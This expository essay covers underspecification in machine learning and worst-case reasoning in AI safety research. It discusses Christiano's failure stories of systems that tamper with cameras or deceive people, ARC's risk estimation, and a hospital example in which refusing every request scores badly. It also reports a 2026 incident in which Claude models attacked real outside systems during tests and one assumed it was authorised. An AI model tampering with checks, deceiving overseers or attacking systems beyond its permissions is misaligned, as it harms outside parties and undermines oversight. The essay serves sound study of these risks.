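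Researchers who discover such faults may have trouble publishing their findings. The psychologist Jeff Bowers, who compares human and machine vision, quotes conference reviewers who criticised papers on vision models' failures for not offering a solution. Geirhos and colleagues offered a remedy, but other researchers can still learn what needs fixing from a paper without one.

### Equal scores, different models

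Developers sometimes can't tell which of several rules their training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same design many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting image classifiers scored nearly the same on the standard test but differed much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. Systems for detecting eye disease also differed on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

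D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and illustrate it with an epidemic. In a simple model, early infections grow at a rate of β − γ, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. Suppose one disease has a β of 0.3 a day and a γ of 0.1, and another has a β of 0.6 and a γ of 0.4. Both grow at 0.2 a day, so the early case numbers fit both equally well. But at its peak, the first disease infects about 30% of the population at once, and the second only about 6%. Further early case counts would do little to tell them apart. Finding out how long people stay infectious would help much more, since that is ten days for the first disease and two and a half for the second.

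The experiments by He and colleagues are a recent example. One of their models was given extra examples in which the less familiar facts appeared only as the second step. It did about as well as the others on the original test, but it did not work out the intermediate answer, such as "Michelle". When the researchers taught it new facts, it memorised them but could not combine them with old ones. The models that did work out the intermediate answer could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but they also failed when the new fact was the second step. These were small models with an unusual design in which layers share parameters, so ordinary language models may behave differently.

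### Choosing which cases to study

These examples suggest that an unusual case deserves study if it recurs at scale, if it does serious harm when it occurs, or if it can distinguish between two explanations when ordinary cases can't. A large fleet of driverless cars will often encounter stopped school buses. A failure that could destroy an airliner is worth studying even if it has never happened. The cat with an elephant's skin is worth studying because it distinguishes between two explanations, even though it is neither common nor harmful.

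Expected harm gives a rough ranking of cases checked for the first two reasons. A case checked for the third is more useful the more the two explanations differ in the result they predict. Suppose a developer thinks a classifier is equally likely to rely on shape or on texture. If either kind would get 95% of ordinary photographs right, testing the classifier on even a million of them will leave the developer just as unsure. But suppose a shape-based classifier would call the strange picture a cat 90% of the time, and a texture-based one 20% of the time. If the classifier gives any other answer, the odds become 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1, in favour of texture. A second such result on an independent picture makes them 64 to 1.

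Almost any unusual case can distinguish between some pair of explanations, so the value of checking one also depends on whether anyone would act on the answer. Suppose the classifier is equally likely to rely on texture or shape. Releasing it would cost $1 million if it relies on texture, and retraining it to rely on shape would cost $100,000. Without more information, the developer should retrain it. A conclusive $5,000 check would reduce the expected cost to $55,000, because half the time the developer wouldn't need to retrain. If retraining cost only $4,000, the developer should retrain without checking. A researcher whose result could change many people's decisions can justify a much more expensive check.

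This test only helps people choose among cases that somebody has already noticed. OpenAI researchers discovered grokking by accident when they left some small experiments running for days instead of hours. None of the three reasons could have justified running them that long, but doing so took little compute.

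## Should AI safety research assume the worst case?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and they often study failures that nobody has seen yet. Some reject a proposed training method if they can describe any plausible way for it to go badly wrong, even if that failure is unlikely or has never happened.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

Several arguments support this standard, and people who use it often fail to distinguish them. How to answer a critic who says that a failure is far-fetched depends on which argument is being used.

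Assuming the worst case is most clearly justified against an opponent, who can seek out a weak point however rare it is. For example, an AI system with harmful aims would look for a harmful plan that the people checking its plans would approve.

Training can also go wrong without an opponent, if most of the systems it might produce are bad. In this case, the risk depends on the proportion of bad systems. If half of the possible systems would have acceptable aims, the developer has an even chance of getting one of them. But even a rare bad result becomes likely over enough training runs. If one run in 1,000 produces a dangerous system, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

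Cryptographers assume the worst because it is convenient. They design codes as if somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does. A code that is secure under this assumption is also secure in easier situations, so they never have to estimate how common spying is. The assumption is not a forecast, so being far-fetched doesn't count against it.

Unlikely failures can also add up. A disgruntled employee probably won't corrupt a company's training data. But if a project has 100 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 63%. So it may be worth somebody's time to prevent even a far-fetched failure.

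Another argument is that researchers should prepare for the worlds where their work would help most. Suppose the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research progresses. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), so a little progress raises p about 25 times as much when p is 50% as when it is 99%. This suggests that researchers who expect success should prepare for a world that is worse than they expect, while those who expect failure should prepare for one that is better. The choice also depends on how likely each world is and how many people are already preparing for it.

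Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. That is a reason to expect somewhat worse results than seem likely, but not to assume the worst.

### Proposals and failure stories

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes a procedure based on worst cases. He proposes a training algorithm and then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he revises or replaces the algorithm. A story counts as plausible unless it contradicts something he knows about the world.

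He expects this to be faster than measuring how an algorithm usually behaves, because a single story is enough to reject it. He can also work with simple, extreme cases, and he doesn't have to predict how AI will develop. One of his examples goes like this:

1. An AI system predicts what a set of cameras would show if it carried out a given plan. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating.
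2. This could fail if the system understands the world better than the raters do. It might find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show a perfect result, and the raters would see nothing wrong.
3. Christiano revises the proposal by adding AI assistants that point out consequences the raters missed, such as a change to the cameras' settings.
4. The revised version could also fail. The system may have learned about things outside the cameras' view through a process too complicated to divide into pieces that the assistants could handle. Then neither the raters nor the assistants can find out about the tampering.

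The failure in step 2 can happen even if such plans are rare. Suppose one plan in a million fakes the video, and a faked video always gets the highest rating. A system that compares 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of choosing a fake, but one that compares ten million is almost certain to choose one.

Christiano next revised the approach to search only for models of the world that predict the videos and that people can understand with help. He imagined a failure in which the system simulates the world atom by atom. Facts about how the atoms relate to anything people care about would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave those facts out. This failure turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the problem returned when he replaced the atoms with concepts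 merely unfamiliar to people, so he revised the approach again.

Nobody has defined "plausible" precisely. A loose enough standard rules out every proposal, and a strict enough one turns the method into an ordinary judgement about what is likely. In the comments on his essay, Christiano replied that he doesn't need a firm line, because researchers can keep removing the most plausible failure until the rest are obviously absurd. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm for which he could no longer tell a plausible failure story. If he didn't find one, he expected to learn which simple situations make alignment hard.

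ARC, the research group that Christiano founded, now hopes to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has seen it fail. It would base the estimate on the model's internal workings, because a deceptive model might behave well on every input a tester tries.

One of the group's researchers illustrates the idea with prime factors. Suppose we score each whole number up to about a billion +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want the average score. If 60 of 100 sampled numbers score +1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. In the alternative, we start with a reason to expect the scores to balance, and we don't assume that the unchecked numbers resemble the sampled ones. The sample then adds only 20 to the total for about a billion numbers, so the estimate stays very close to zero, as the true average is.

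This works only if the starting assumption is sound, and a trained network may have structure that breaks it. ARC wants to detect such structure as training creates it and use it to correct the estimate. One of its best results so far is for simple networks, with accuracy averaged over random parameter settings. The researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of a network with structure, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

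### Safe but useless plans

Critics object that the plan with the best worst case is often a bad plan. As a hypothetical example, three AI assistants for a hospital have scores out of 100 for how well they serve patients.

| Assistant | Ordinary request | Worst request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 10 | 10 |
| Answers every request | 90 | 0 |
| Passes doubtful requests to a doctor | 75 | 60 |

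If the hospital had to choose between an assistant that refuses everything and one that answers everything, picking the best worst case would lead it to the one that refuses, which no hospital would want. The hospital could instead require a score of at least 50 on every request. Only the assistant that consults a doctor passes, and its average must also be at least 50, because an average can't be lower than the lowest score.

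Christiano's method is closer to setting a minimum score, because he also rejects any algorithm that would leave an AI system unable to compete with less careful ones. A system that refuses everything would fail that requirement.

The remaining worry is that no algorithm will pass. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning system can make good predictions in every conceivable world, but more modest guarantees are possible. Suppose a program decides each day which of ten forecasters to believe about whether it will rain, and an opponent controls the weather. The program can't guarantee accurate forecasts, but a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters who have done well, guarantees that over T days with N forecasters it will make on average at most √(T × ln N / 2) more mistakes than the best forecaster. For ten forecasters and 10,000 days, that is about 107 extra mistakes.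 Similarly, it might be possible to guarantee that an AI system won't deliberately harm its users, even if we can't guarantee that it is right about everything, though nobody has shown how.

Software engineers often use a standard between the average and the worst case, such as the response time that 99% of requests stay under. This works well for page load times but would be a poor way to judge the risk of catastrophes, because it ignores whatever happens in the other 1%.

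### When ability is uneven

The essay *On Jaggedness* warns against judging an AI system with uneven skills by its weakest one. It includes a toy model of a job as a series of tasks whose success rates multiply together. Suppose an AI system succeeds at three tasks 99%, 99% and 30% of the time, while a person succeeds 80%, 80% and 90% of the time. The AI system would complete the job 29% of the time and the person 58%. If the AI system did the first two tasks and the person did the third, they would complete it 88% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the 30% would think the system wasn't ready, and would miss a large change in how people could do the job.

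The gain depends on being able to separate the tasks. If they come mixed together and nobody knows which ones the system will get wrong, people can't safely hand over any of them. The essay also accepts that worst-case performance matters more when a system works across a wide domain and a mistake could cause irreversible harm.

Alignment researchers can agree with nearly all of this, because their worst case is a system with strong abilities and bad aims. To assess that danger, they need to know how well a model can deceive people at its best. Its mistakes in arithmetic do little to reduce the danger. A weak skill can even make a strong one more dangerous, as in the essay's example of a system that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging people's intentions.

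### Imagined failures and real ones

Christiano's stories involve systems that simulate physics or reason from a list of axioms, and real neural networks don't do either so neatly. Critics therefore doubt that we can learn much about real failures from his stories. He replies that powerful networks will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He also knows of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails on a simple model would succeed on a messy one. But he accepts that experiments may reveal problems nobody has imagined.

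A real failure in 2026 had a much simpler cause than those in his stories. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had attacked real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

Anthropic's tests before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within the permitted area. Researchers could imagine such a case without exotic theory, because a test meant to be isolated can turn out not to be. This supports asking what would happen if an assumption were false. But the right assumption is easy to choose in hindsight, and a list of everything that could be wrong with a test would be very long. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation,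 an ordinary engineering measure, would have prevented the incidents.

The incidents also show that an average can reveal little about an unusual situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million, but most of the other runs never put a model in a comparable situation. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Those percentages are also uncertain. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

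Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it said that the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it said it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models had said they believed. By then it had replayed parts of the incidents with altered clues. Clearer clues that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It did so much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. As with the picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, the researchers needed artificial cases to distinguish between explanations that fitted the original behaviour.

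### Learning from what people can measure

Other safety researchers think the field would learn more by working on problems it can measure. They point out that machine learning has advanced more through trial and error than through theory. For example, many computer vision researchers spent years treating vision as applied mathematics, but networks trained on large image collections did better. New methods also make old ones obsolete. An AI safety researcher in the late 2000s would have struggled to invent a technique that still applied after deep learning took over, but could have built a lasting dataset or trained students.

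Christiano agrees with much of this. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experimental work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental research to continue at the same time. He also hoped that algorithms designed for the worst case would outlast changes in AI, because they don't depend on the details of current systems. Nobody can test that hope until such an algorithm exists. His stronger reply is his example of the system that tampers with its cameras and gets excellent ratings, which shows that measured progress is reassuring only if the measurements would detect the failure.

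Researchers can try to use difficult cases to build better measurements. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that average scores hide failures when goals conflict, when the people affected disagree, and when a model lacks information it needs. They call these edge cases, although some are common in office work. In one test, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a film's "initial exhibition date" to enter on a form. The film had a festival premiere, a cinema run, an online event and a streaming release, and the model gave the date of the online event. The researchers marked this as a failure because the right date depends on what "exhibition" means on the form, and the model didn't ask.

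Researchers gave four models 91 prompts, each designed to look routine while concealing a problem. Only 13.7% of the 364 answers handled the problem properly, and 27.2% handled it at least partly. Because every prompt concealed a problem, these results don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The four models were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

Another language model graded each answer. On a sample of 50, it agreed with the majority of three human graders 84% of the time, but only 71% when the difficulty was missing information. In those cases it tended to accept a definite answer with caveats when the human graders wanted the model to ask a question or decline to answer. Bao and colleagues say that ordinary scores can miss such failures, but their main results don't include ordinary helpfulness scores for the same answers, so the pilot illustrates the problem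 without measuring its size. A benchmark like this also needs some straightforward prompts, because otherwise a model could score well by asking a question before every task.

### A low risk and weak evidence

A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models centred on the difference between a good guess and adequate evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It divided the argument into claims that readers could challenge separately, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown, severe misalignment across most situations was very unlikely. It also listed ways it might be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, or misbehave only in situations that are hard to find.

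METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

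An invented example shows how both judgements can be right. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the developer's checks clear 95% of safe models. If the checks also clear half of dangerous models, a clear result reduces the chance only to 5.5%. If they clear just 1% of dangerous models, it falls to about 0.1%. The assessor could reasonably call the risk low in both cases, but with the weaker checks that judgement comes mostly from the assessor's initial estimate.

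Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their agreement depended mainly on the model's limited ability, so it may not apply to the next model. If a model couldn't do catastrophic harm even if it tried, a best guess may be enough for deciding how to use it. For a more capable model, the developer would need checks that a misaligned model would probably fail.
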